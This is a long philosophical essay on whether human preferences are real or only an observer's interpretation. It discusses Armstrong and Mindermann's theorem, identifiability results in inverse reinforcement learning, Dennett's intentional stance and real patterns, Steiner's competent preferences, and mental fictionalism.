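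We could also ask her what she wants. One commenter on Kokotajlo's argument suggested that an account of a person should have to fit statements such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now", which would seem to exclude an account on which she has no goals. Armstrong replied that making such a statement is also something people do, and that we have to decide whether to believe it. Her policy already includes everything she would say about herself. The indifferent account predicts that she will say she wants fruit, but on that account she says it without wanting anything.

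People nevertheless attribute goals and mistakes to each other, and often agree. Since Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation or a preference for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An engineer could build them into a machine, perhaps without realising it. Suppose she trains a program to detect clickbait, which is roughly what people click on but don't really want to see. She relies on her own ideas about what people want when she labels the examples.

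The word "normative" may suggest more than the argument establishes. The hospital clerk who assumed that a patient wanted to avoid pain was making a prediction, and she could check it by phoning him. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the patient would say on the phone. If the observer and a rival agree about everything the patient would do and say, the observer can't defend his account by arguing that it predicts behaviour better. He can still defend it with a claim about the patient's brain or a view about what wanting something is, and neither has to be a claim about what anyone ought to want.

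### What behaviour reveals once we assume a planner

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its actions, usually assume a particular planner, or way of turning goals into actions. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* notes that problems remain even for someone with perfectly coherent preferences. Savage's theorem lets us derive her utilities from her choices, but only if she chooses between far more options than anyone ever faces, including nonsensical ones.

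Researchers often assume that people choose at random, but are less likely to choose an option the worse it is. In the simplest version, the logarithm of the ratio of two options' probabilities equals the difference between their values. If the office worker ticks fruit on three forms out of four, fruit is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more to her than chocolate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this isn't enough to identify her goals, because choices reveal only differences in total value, which depend on her immediate rewards, how much she discounts the future and what she expects to happen. To separate the three, economists have to make assumptions about some of them in advance. For example, they can assume that a player who is serving gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, then try to infer what he believes about his chances.

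*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much we can learn about rewards under three standard planners. If people make random mistakes of the kind just described, unlimited data would let us rank all policies correctly in the environment where we observed their behavior. If people never make mistakes, we can learn which policies are best but usually not how the others compare. For example, if someone always takes chocolate, we can't tell whether she would rather have fruit or nothing.

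These guarantees fail if the environment changes at all. Suppose that a vending machine gives fruit or chocolate with equal probability, that the office worker values a turn on it at 1, and that nobody sees her choose between the two snacks. Fruit might be worth 1,000 to her and chocolate −998, or the other way round, since both average 1. Now someone adjusts the machine to give fruit 51 per cent of the time. On the first set of values, a turn is worth 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 998 ≈ 21. On the second, it is worth about −19, and she should walk past. Her behaviour at the original machine doesn't rule out either set, so an observer could exclude them only by assuming that nobody cares that much about snacks.

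A slightly wrong planner can also lead to large errors. If we assume her mistakes are random, we can misjudge how random they are and still rank her policies correctly, but Skalse and Abate proved that this is the only kind of error that is always safe. Even a tiny error about how much she discounts the future can lead us to a reward function almost unrelated to hers. These worst cases don't show that large errors are typical. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate planners led to smaller errors about rewards.

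People like the office worker create a further difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (worth −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). She divides any reward that is t steps away by 1 + t. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth

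−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it beats going home, which is worth 0. Once she has the membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits are together worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. She has paid for the membership and got nothing from it.

Here we know both her rewards and her planner, but it is unclear which policy is best for her, because the answer depends on whether we ask before or after she buys. Skalse and Abate proved that if someone discounts the future in any way other than by a constant factor per step, we generally can't learn enough about their rewards from their behaviour to identify the best policy. People seem to discount roughly the way she does.

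An observer can also easily mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. The paper analyses a standard method that infers rewards from people's choices between short sequences of events. The method assumes that people judge each sequence only by the rewards within it, although they also care about what will follow. When each sequence is a single step, the method learns the long-term value of each situation and treats it as an immediate reward.

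This can produce terrible advice. Suppose someone repeatedly spends 98 days at home (worth 0 each), one day on an unpleasant train (−1) and one day at a festival (20). She averages 0.19 a day. An assistant infers from her repeated trips that a day on the train is worth 1. It calculates that her current routine averages 0.21 a day and that staying on the train forever would average 1, so it recommends staying on the train, the worst life available to her. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to advice this bad when the real rewards are large but rare.

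Other researchers have studied people whose mistakes depend on what they have learned. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) considered an observer who tries to infer a person's rewards while that person is still learning to act well. They proved that some inference methods are reliable under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

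Some people also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Suppose fruit is pleasant on half of all afternoons, but the office worker remembers a fifth of the unpleasant ones as pleasant. She will act as if fruit were pleasant 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60 per cent of the time. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that if we see only her actions, we can't distinguish her from an unbiased person for whom fruit really is pleasant that often.

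An experiment can sometimes expose a bias that passive observation would miss. In confirmation bias, how much a person distorts an experience depends on what she already expects. If experimenters repeatedly give her unpleasant fruit, she will give it up if she is unbiased, but if she is biased and already confident that she likes fruit, she may explain away each bad experience and carry on. Biechy and colleagues calculated how many bad experiences are enough to distinguish these two cases. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in such an experiment. Biechy and colleagues also start with only two candidate explanations of her behaviour, which rules out the degenerate ones by assumption.

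### Is the preference hidden or missing?

These theorems leave open whether the office worker has a definite preference. Two calculators can give the same answer to every multiplication, even though one adds repeatedly and the other looks up the answer in a table. Each uses a definite method, even if nobody can discover it by pressing the buttons. In the same way, Alice's two programs make the same call for different reasons. A realist who thinks preferences are states of mind can therefore accept Theorem 1 and look for evidence inside the head. The theorem is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to define preferences by choices and still say that people sometimes choose badly.

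Some of the rival accounts also differ in more than their labels. A planner covers every possible reward function, so each account implies something about what the office worker would do if her goals were different. If chocolate were worth more to her than fruit, she would still tick fruit on the form on the indifferent account, but would tick chocolate on the temptation account. Her policy doesn't settle which is right, because it covers only what she does with her actual goals. If neuroscientists found a brain state that tracked how good fruit is for her, and changing it changed her ticks accordingly, the indifferent account would be hard to believe. But they would have needed some reason to interpret the state as tracking that.

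The sign-flipped account may describe the same person in different words. It uses "reward" for a quantity that she mostly keeps low, which we would ordinarily call a cost. Armstrong and Mindermann could say that insisting on the ordinary meaning is itself a normative assumption. But it looks more like a rule about how to use a word than a claim about her, and a realist can consistently adopt it.

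The disagreement between her colleagues is harder to resolve. Suppose we learn that a stable signal in the office worker's brain gives fruit a value of 1 and chocolate a value of 0, and that the smell of chocolate at the trolley adds 1.5 to chocolate. On the weak-willed account, this 1.5 is a distortion in her planner. We could equally assign it to her reward function, so that chocolate at the trolley really is worth 1.5 to her and she makes no mistake. (Dividing all the rewards by 1.5 keeps them between −1 and 1.) Both descriptions have the same numbers and mechanism, so further brain scans may not help us choose between them.

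Armstrong concludes that the division between goals and mistakes is a stance we adopt towards a person, rather than a natural fact about the world. This goes beyond what he and Mindermann proved. A realist could hold that what a person wants is whatever she would endorse after calm reflection, and that the 1.5 is a distortion because the office worker would pay to be rid of it. Her willingness to pay is part of her policy, so Theorem 1 applies to it too, and someone can always treat the payment as another mistake. But the realist is proposing an account of what wanting is, not trying to infer her preference from the payment without any assumptions. If his account is right, there is a fact about whether she wants the fruit. He still has to show that calm reflection determines what she wants, and is not just one of several standpoints from which we could have chosen to describe her.

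## Preferences as patterns that help predict people

Armstrong took the word "stance" from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that beliefs and desires are perfectly objective, but visible only to someone who interprets people in a particular way. Most of his colleagues thought these two views incompatible. If Dennett is right, we can call the office worker's weakness of will an interpretation and still ask whether it is correct.

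### Three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can look at an alarm clock and tell when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we can no longer assume it will work as designed, so we have to use the physical stance again.

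From the intentional stance, which Dennett had already described in *Intentional Systems* (1971), we treat the thing as a rational agent:

1. We work out what it ought to believe. As a first approximation, this is every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has put it in a position to learn.
2. We work out what it ought to want. For people, Dennett starts with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. He adds whatever they believe to be good for them, or to be the best means to something else they want.
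3. We predict that it will do what best serves those desires, given those beliefs.

The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard when the evidence requires it. A new colleague who knows only that the office worker is human can predict that she will turn up when free snacks arrive, and that she won't take a banana she has just seen someone drop on the floor. To get the same predictions from physics, he would have to trace light into her eyes and signals through her nerves.

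The method is much less help in predicting a choice between fruit and chocolate, since a rational agent might want either. Dennett accepts this kind of limit. He says that in a typical chess position perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, and the intentional stance may not tell us which of those a player will choose. He also warns that language can make desires look more precise than they are. If a waiter asks a customer how many baked beans she wants, any number she gives will be more specific than her desire. Similarly, the office worker may state a more definite preference than they have when a form offers two boxes to tick.

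We can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. In Dennett's example, we could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But we already knew that the lectern would stay put, so attributing this belief and desire to it doesn't help us predict anything new. With people, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

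The observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is a fact about the people observed. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone and would therefore have no use for beliefs and desires, which might suggest that desires are a product of our ignorance. Dennett replies that the Martians would still miss patterns in what people do. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond in much the same way to all of them. Or suppose a woman tells her husband on the phone to pick up some wine because he is bringing his boss to dinner. A human eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating what happens at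 every junction on the way.

### Five black bars

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses an example to explain what he means by a pattern that is really there. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row was meant to alternate ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so that each frame would show five black bars. Random noise changed some of the dots, by a different amount in each frame.

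Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, the sender can instead give the rule for the bars and the positions of the nine exceptions. The positions take about ten bits each, or about 90 in total. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

The saving shrinks as the noise increases. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code still needs about 730 bits for the exceptions. If half are wrong, it needs all 900 bits, and no pattern is left, even though the same program produced the frame. McAllister lists projectability as a second criterion Dennett used to separate real patterns from spurious ones. Roughly, a pattern is projectable if it continues in new data. A real preference should therefore help us predict what someone will do next, as well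 as summarise what she has done.

As Dennett presents him, the philosopher Jerry Fodor set a stricter standard, under which beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern we dimly see in behaviour also exists in the brain, in a purer form, with the noise added later. Dennett answers with another set of frames, made by almost the reverse process. He scattered black dots in five blurry clusters, then repeatedly picked a few neighbouring dots at random and made them all match the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although no rule about tens had produced them. Similarly, the office worker might reliably choose comfort over pain without anything in her brain that resembles a ranking. This would matter little to Dennett, but a realist who thinks of preferences as inner states would say that he was no longer talking about preferences.

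Two people can also find different patterns in the same data. Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. He expects only 5 per cent of his bets to fail, but his calculations take much longer. Brown may say that his pattern is the real one. Jones can reply that he is getting just as rich with less work, which he couldn't do if his pattern were an illusion.

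### Rabbits and raw eel

The idea that nothing determines which of several rival interpretations is right goes back to Dennett's teacher W. V. O. Quine, who applied it to language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example. A rabbit runs past, and a translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit" and confirms it by pointing at other animals and asking "gavagai?" A second translator writes down "undetached rabbit part" and gets the same confirmations, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one, such as an ear.

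Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, rather than that the right one is hard to discover. This relies on his view that only what people do in observable circumstances matters to meaning. Someone who thinks the speaker's brain could settle the question can accept everything in the story and still reject his conclusion.

Other philosophers looked for principles that would exclude the stranger interpretations. Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, relied on charity, which means interpreting people as mostly right by our own standards. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, makes this requirement more exact. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to work out what Karl believes and desires. Lewis says we should give Karl the beliefs that our way of reasoning would have produced from his evidence. These may differ from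 our own beliefs, because his evidence may have misled him. Karl's desires should be roughly those that our basic values would produce in someone with his beliefs. Lewis says "roughly" because training can change people's values. Karl may, for example, have learned to like raw eel.

A second principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his bodily movements, ideally by making each action the one with the highest expected utility. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that the two principles add nothing if we apply them so loosely that any behaviour confirms them, for example by inventing a new desire to explain each movement.

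The principles can conflict when applied more strictly. Suppose most of us would put health first. Charity is then a reason to think the office worker wants the fruit and slips up at the trolley, while the second principle is a reason to think she wants what she reaches for. Lewis requires only that an interpretation mostly fit the principles, so people who weigh charity and her actions differently could disagree about what she wants.

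Lewis says his real question is how the physical facts about Karl determine what he wants, and how far they do, rather than how we could find out what he wants. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not want different things. If the physical facts leave open which of two things Karl wants, then there is no fact about which he wants, and no hidden preference to discover.

### Ella's dinner

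Davidson did not find rival interpretations very troubling, and compared them to temperature scales. The air can be 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and nobody infers that temperature is unreal. Dennett thinks the comparison is flawed, because two good interpretations can lead to different predictions.

In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones interpret Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but sometimes they make different predictions, perhaps about whether she will order steak or lobster, or even whether she will kill herself. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about her. Both are right on 850 and both are wrong on 50. They disagree on the other 100, and each is right on half of those, so each gets 900 right in total. If there is no pattern in which of them is right when they disagree, neither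 can use his mistakes to improve. When Ella orders the steak that only Brown predicted, Jones can treat his error as noise, just as Brown does when he is wrong. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact would make one account correct about Ella's real beliefs and desires and the other mistaken.

A realist has a good reply to this version of the case. Where Brown and Jones disagree, each predicts Ella no better than a coin toss. A third observer could attribute to her only the preferences they agree on, guess where they disagree, and predict her just as well. So perhaps Ella has only the agreed preferences, with gaps where the two accounts differ. Realists can accept gaps, as long as it is a fact about her that she has them.

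Dennett could answer that the third account may be much longer than the two rivals. Each rival simplifies Ella in its own way, and there might be no simple principle behind a list of everything they have in common. But then the main reason for keeping the rivals is that they are shorter, and it is less clear why we should learn more about what Ella wants from a shorter description.

### Scoring a preference for bananas

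Charlie Steiner made a similar idea more quantitative while trying to restate Goodhart's law, the law that a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises for it. People usually state the law by comparing the measure with a person's True Values, but Steiner denies that people have any. He replaces them with competent preferences. For example, he competently prefers two bananas to one if modelling him as an agent with that preference helps predict him across a wide range of situations. The preference is incompetent if his answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which he hears the arguments, even if he sincerely says he prefers two.

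He suggests scoring a model of a person by the bits of prediction it provides minus the bits needed to describe it. Suppose an observer watches a man choose 100 times between one banana and two. If she has no idea what he will choose, she needs one bit to record each choice, or 100 in all. If she expects him to take two bananas 95 per cent of the time, and he does, an efficient code needs only about 29 bits, because surprises are rare. Knowing his preference therefore saves her about 71 bits. In the table, where all the numbers are invented, adding a simple preference lengthens the model's description by 20 bits.

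| What he does | Model | Bits saved | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes two 95 times in 100 | Prefers two | 71 | 20 | 51 |
| Takes two 60 times in 100 | Prefers two | 3 | 20 | −17 |
| Usually takes two when asked one way and one when asked another | Prefers two | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| The same | Choice depends on the wording | 71 | 40 | 31 |

In the last case, the observer can predict him well, but only with a model on which he has no single preference about bananas.

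One of Steiner's readers wondered whether this means that people always get what they want. If someone only ever gets one banana, the best model of him might seem to be that he wants one. Steiner answered that a model's score depends on how well it predicts the person, not on how often he gets what he wants. Someone who has received one banana at a time all his life may complain, bargain and look in other people's bags, and a desire for two would explain this.

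The score is less objective than the arithmetic makes it look. The model that best predicts Steiner might describe his nerve cells without mentioning preferences, so he has to consider only models that treat him as an agent, and he admits that he can't yet define these. He also needs a list of the actions open to him. He is physically able to make some sequence of movements that would cure cancer, but his failure to make it is no evidence that he likes cancer. For now he relies on common sense to exclude such actions. Two observers who disagree about what counts as an agent, or about what a person is able to do, could give the same preference different scores.

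The score also doesn't measure how much something matters to a person. Someone can be very consistent about trivial things and confused about what she cares about deeply. Competent preferences can also conflict. Steiner's example is a man who wants bacon and wants to stay slim, and both desires help predict what he does. Similarly, the office worker's wish to eat well may explain the forms she fills in and her gym membership, while her wish for sugar explains what she eats at four o'clock. Sometimes, though, the evidence overwhelmingly favors one preference over its opposite. We predict what the people who run a dolphin pool will do far better if we suppose they want the water clean than if we suppose they want it full of litter.

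### The ideal gas law

Steiner compares competent preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, temperature and amount. For example, halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure. The law works well for the air in a bicycle pump but fails for steam that is about to condense, because it leaves out the attraction between molecules. It isn't fundamental physics, but it is useful within its limits. Steiner thinks we have many similar regularities about what people want, and no Theory of Everything behind them.

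This comparison may support realism more than he intends. A gas has a definite pressure even when the law gives the wrong figure, and physicists can use the behaviour of molecules to explain where and why the law fails. Similarly, the office worker could have definite preferences that our everyday models describe imperfectly.

Steiner expects human preferences to stop existing in sufficiently strange circumstances. Boiling points might be a similar case. Water boils at 100°C at sea level, but a single water molecule has no boiling point, so no better instrument could find one. His essay *Goodhart* replaces the search for True Values with the more modest aim of landing somewhere in the "fuzzy blob of values" that observers could reasonably attribute to us.

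### A hard inference or a missing answer?

Steiner's case against True Values rests on the choices an observer has to make when inferring what a person wants. With the office worker, he has to decide whether to study her body alone or to include the phone on which she has set a reminder to eat fruit. He has to decide which of her circumstances to consider, and how to infer a preference from her behaviour, her words or her brain. If the form and the trolley suggest different preferences, he needs a way to resolve the conflict. He also has to extend the result to snacks she has never seen. Steiner thinks no way of making these choices is privileged, and that different choices can lead to very different results.

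One reader didn't think preferences that vary with circumstances posed much difficulty. He might prefer apples in his ancestors' environment and Doritos in this one, and an AI could check which environment he is in before choosing his food. Steiner answered that people aren't consistent within a single environment either. Someone who tries to build a person's overall preferences out of smaller, local ones will find the same contradictions in even the smallest ones.

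Another reader objected that the whole list concerns inference. It shows that a good set of values for a person would be hard to find or define, but such a set could still exist. Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the naive picture that people have a utility function and we can judge an AI by comparing its results with that function. The reader found this confusing, since Steiner seemed to be calling the picture wrong because it was too hard to apply.

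The objection is right about the list. An archaeologist who dates a bone also has to choose a sample, a method and a correction for contamination, and different choices give different dates, but the animal still died in one particular year. We need some reason to think that preferences are different. Lewis supplies one, because on his account wanting something just is being assigned that desire by the interpretation that best fits the principles. If neither the principles nor the physical facts favour one interpretation over the others, no further fact about what the person wants could make one right and the others wrong. Steiner's conclusion follows much more easily with this premise, but someone who thinks that desires are inner states has no reason to accept the premise.

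In a separate exchange, a critic argued that Steiner was confusing a messy description with a messy reality. The critic thought the line between real values and mere biases would look untidy until someone found the right concept, just as cell biology had wrongly seemed hopelessly untidy to him as a student. Steiner responded with an example about compression. Suppose a billion bits of data can be compressed to 100 million. The shorter version might consist of a few simple rules that account for most of the data, plus a list of exceptions. It might instead have a few simple rules that account for some of the data, some less simple ones that account for more, and so on. Or nearly all of it might be a tangle in which changing a few bits would change everything. Only the first possibility resembles a hidden set of True Values, and neither Steiner nor the critic could show which is true of people.

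### Empathy and the thermometer

The exchange between Armstrong and a commenter called Veedrac began with the theorem that a person's policy doesn't determine her goals. Veedrac accepted the mathematics but doubted that it applied to real people, since simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes but reliably does the opposite of what would bring them about.

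In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that a preference is an interpretation someone adopts for a purpose. Dennett's purpose is to predict what a person will do, whereas Armstrong wants to know what would satisfy them, and he thinks an interpretation that is good for prediction can be poor for this purpose.

He suggests that the two seem to go together because evolution gave humans what he calls an empathy machine. We predict other people partly by using the machinery that produces our own goals and our sense of what is reasonable. Reusing this machinery was presumably easier than evolving a separate system for prediction. As a result, we all interpret one another in similar ways, and our interpretations feel like observations. Our ancestors applied the same machinery to the weather and concluded that gods controlled it. "Thor is angry" seems a simple explanation of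 lightning to a brain like ours, though it is far more complicated than electromagnetism. An AI without our empathy might find it simpler to suppose that people are fully rational.

But empathy predicts people quite well and storms very badly. That difference must have something to do with people, which counts against part of this argument. Other people probably run on the same machinery as we do, so we can predict them much as one calculator can predict another of the same model. When empathy succeeds, then, we learn something about the other person. Armstrong can reply that we learn how she works, which he never disputed, and that dividing those workings into goals and mistakes is still up to us.

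Veedrac's main reply was an analogy with temperature. Many numerical scales can represent temperature, including some that give hotter things lower numbers. Anders Celsius's original scale, for example, put the boiling point of water at 0 and its freezing point at 100. Someone who tried to heat a room by maximising the number on an unknown scale might freeze it. Yet some things are objectively hotter than others. Veedrac argued that the existence of many possible preference functions likewise doesn't make preferences subjective. He would rather have a happy and meaningful life than one of pure agony, and he thought that anyone who denied this would be factually wrong.

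Armstrong denied that a generic outside observer would describe people as having any particular set of preferences. This didn't bother him much, because humans can use empathy and self-reflection to define their preferences well enough for human purposes. An AI would need something like the human empathy module to attribute preferences to people as we do, even if it could predict them perfectly without it.

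The temperature analogy works well against the sign-flipped accounts of the office worker, which may only reverse the scale. Heat flows from hotter things to colder ones whichever way the scale runs, so we can find out which end is hot. We might hope to do the same for preferences by looking at how people feel when they get what they supposedly want.

The temperature analogy works less well for the disagreement between her colleagues. Replacing "she wants fruit but gives in to temptation" with "she wants chocolate at four o'clock" changes which snack she ranks first, and therefore what the canteen should do for her, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer. To make the analogy fit, Veedrac would need something that stays the same across the rival accounts and settles which snack she prefers.

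In his last comment, he proposed the emotional state of liking as a candidate. On his account, to prefer something is roughly to like it more, and a superintelligent outside observer who completely understood conscious experience could know whether a person was in that state. He asked Armstrong to imagine such an observer. This plausibly explains why agony is worse for us than happiness. But the office worker may like the taste of chocolate more and the thought of having eaten fruit more. An observer who knew exactly how strong each feeling was would still need a reason to treat one of them, or some weighted sum, as her preference.

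### Realists or not?

Dennett's descriptions of his view sometimes sound realist and sometimes anti-realist. In 1987 he sketched an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, though we can hardly do without the words (quoted in Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*). In a 1991 paper he called his position mild realism and compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Some critics had told him that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and others that they are obviously real. At the end of the paper he declined to say whether he was a realist or an instrumentalist (someone who treats such talk as a tool for prediction), because he thought his view was "clearer than either of the labels". According to *Really Real Patterns* (2022), it remains unclear how far the account is committed to realism. That paper proposes a stricter test,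 under which a physical system really contains a pattern only if a short program could translate the system's states into the pattern.

If realism about preferences means that what a person prefers doesn't depend on which model an observer chooses, these views fall between realism and anti-realism, and how close they are to each depends on the preference. On every interpretation Dennett would allow, people prefer comfort to agony, so he can treat this as simply true. He excludes interpretations on which people pursue agony incompetently from the start, by defining desires as what we attribute to someone whom we treat as rational. When good interpretations tie, he is an anti-realist about which is correct, though he considers the tie an objective fact. Steiner's comparison with the gas law puts him in much the same position, further from fictionalism than his earlier remark that preferences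 exist in a useful fiction.

They disagree about how often two interpretations fit equally well. In 1981, Dennett called radically different interpretations a negligible worry in practice, at least for anything as complicated as a human being. He gave the example of a simple thermostat. It could just as well control the water level in a tank, so little about it makes its one "belief" a belief about heat. If we give it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, heating rooms soon becomes the only job it fits.

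This is a good argument for settling what a belief or desire is about. A person's countless connections with the world leave little doubt that the office worker craves the chocolate and not the wrapper. But the argument doesn't help us decide whether the craving is one of her goals or an obstacle to them, because more connections give us more behaviour to explain but no way to divide it between the two.

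## Preferences as fictional objects

Fictionalists think that talk about what people want works like talk about fictional characters, or that it should. People say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street without believing that he really did. Similarly, when two interpretations of the office worker are equally good, her colleagues could go on saying "she really wants the fruit" without meaning it literally.

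### True in the story

In the simplest version, every sentence about someone's desires is short for a longer one. "She wants the fruit" means "according to folk psychology, she wants the fruit", where folk psychology is the everyday theory that people act on beliefs and desires. The longer sentence can be true even if nobody has ever wanted anything, just as it is true that, according to the story of Cinderella, a pumpkin turned into a coach.

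Joyce points out in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide* that Einstein's theory contains nothing about the star 66 Tauri, but together with observations it implies that the sun's gravity bends that star's light. In the same way, folk psychology and a tick on a form together imply that this particular office worker wants fruit, though the theory contains nothing about her.

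Some fictionalists don't use the prefix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version in which speakers only pretend to assert something, and another in which they assert whatever real facts would make the sentence true in the story. In the second version, the colleague who says "she wants the fruit" is asserting that she ticks fruit on forms, would pay for a trolley without chocolate, and so on.

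Stories leave some questions open. Joyce has no view on whether Cinderella has forty-six chromosomes, and he suspects that nothing settles it. This could explain why the office worker's colleagues can't end their argument. Folk psychology allows for both weakness of will and posing, and it may contain nothing that decides between them in her case. Joyce adds that such gaps seldom cause trouble, because they concern things the audience doesn't care about. Here the audience does care, because the canteen has to decide whether to take the chocolate off the trolley.

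Hermeneutic fictionalists think that ordinary talk about preferences is already make-believe, so they have to explain why some people insist that they mean every word. Joyce replies that people can make-believe without noticing. Someone may say a sentence every day and still be disposed to deny it when a philosopher asks her seriously. Wallace, in *Mental Fictionalism*, mentions people who say that sunset is at 7.52. They know that the earth turns, yet they don't feel that they are pretending. But they stop claiming that the sun moves as soon as anyone brings up astronomy, whereas most people would presumably still insist that they want things after hearing every argument that they don't.

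That makes the revolutionary version, on which people ought to start pretending, easier to defend. Its supporters have to show that pretending is better than either believing or keeping quiet. The change must also make some difference to speakers. Otherwise, as Joyce notes, we could interpret people as having been pretending all along.

### An inner shopping list

Hans Vaihinger, the philosopher of "as if", counted a claim as a fiction only if its users know it to be false. Toon's *Fictionalism and intentionality* uses Vaihinger's distinction between semi-fictions and real fictions. A semi-fiction, such as a frictionless surface, is false but coherent. A real fiction is incoherent, though scientists may still need it. Vaihinger's example of a real fiction was the atom of nineteenth-century physics, which had mass but took up no space.

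Philosophers were slow to apply fictionalism to the mind. When Wallace drafted her chapter in 2007, she found fictionalist accounts of numbers, morality and possible worlds, but none of mental states in general. The first book on the subject, also called *Mental Fictionalism* and edited by Tamás Demeter, Ted Parent and Adam Toon, came out in 2022. Toon's *Mind as Metaphor* followed in 2023.

Toon starts from a myth by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars about people whose language describes only behaviour. In Sellars's version, a genius called Jones gives them a theory that inner episodes rather like speech cause what people do. In Toon's version, Jones gives them metaphors instead. He suggests treating memory as if it were an inner notebook and desire an inner shopping list, but warns that the notebook and the list don't exist.

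Such metaphors can still convey facts. If someone says that George's money troubles are a heavy burden, she is pretending that he is carrying something, but she also conveys that his account is overdrawn and that he lies awake. If George had just won the lottery, she would have said something false. Similarly, someone who says that the office worker "wants the fruit" is pretending that the worker has an inner list with fruit on it, but is really asserting a range of facts about how the worker behaves. Toon doesn't think that anyone could replace the metaphor with a complete list of those facts, and he says that metaphors fit to varying degrees. For example, it helps to imagine that a lost dog has its address in an inner notebook, even though the dog can't read the address out.

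Despite his book's title, Toon is close to a realist about preferences as this reference defines them. He says a person has her mental states because of how she behaves, and would have them even if nobody were around to describe her. In his view, only the inner list is a fiction. But the metaphor doesn't help us decide which of the office worker's colleagues is right. A list headed by fruit fits the forms she fills in, and one headed by chocolate fits what she does in the afternoons, but each fits the rest of her behaviour badly.

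Toon rejects the inner list because he thinks the idea makes no sense. Our ordinary concept of representation comes from things like maps and written sentences, which represent by social convention, and there are no social conventions inside the head. He allows that scientists might one day develop a technical notion that avoids this problem. His argument works against the view that a desire is literally an inner sentence, but not against the view that a preference is a disposition to choose. A neuroscientist who finds cells that fire faster for better juice doesn't need conventions either, just as a forester doesn't need them to tell a tree's age from its rings.

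### Does pretending require desires?

Lynne Baker argued in 1987 that people who deny the existence of beliefs commit "cognitive suicide", because they have to believe that there are no beliefs in order to assert it. Paul Churchland, who denied that there are beliefs, had already argued in 1981 that this kind of objection begs the question. It assumes that asserting something involves a belief, whereas he expected neuroscientists to explain assertion in other terms.

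Toon thinks fictionalists face a harder version of the objection. Churchland claimed only that certain mental states don't exist. Fictionalists add that people treat those states as a fiction, but pretending itself seems to require mental states such as imagination, an intention to pretend and perhaps a desire to get something out of it.

Wallace's answer is much like Churchland's. Something goes on in the brain whenever we would ordinarily say a person is pretending, and we can use it to distinguish pretence from sincere speech even if "pretending" describes it poorly. That removes the contradiction, but it leaves the explanation of pretence to a science that doesn't exist yet. Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, recommends fictionalism to people like Churchland as a way to avoid refuting themselves. They can distinguish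 truths that have a storytelling prefix from truths that don't, without claiming that the latter represent reality in any deep sense.

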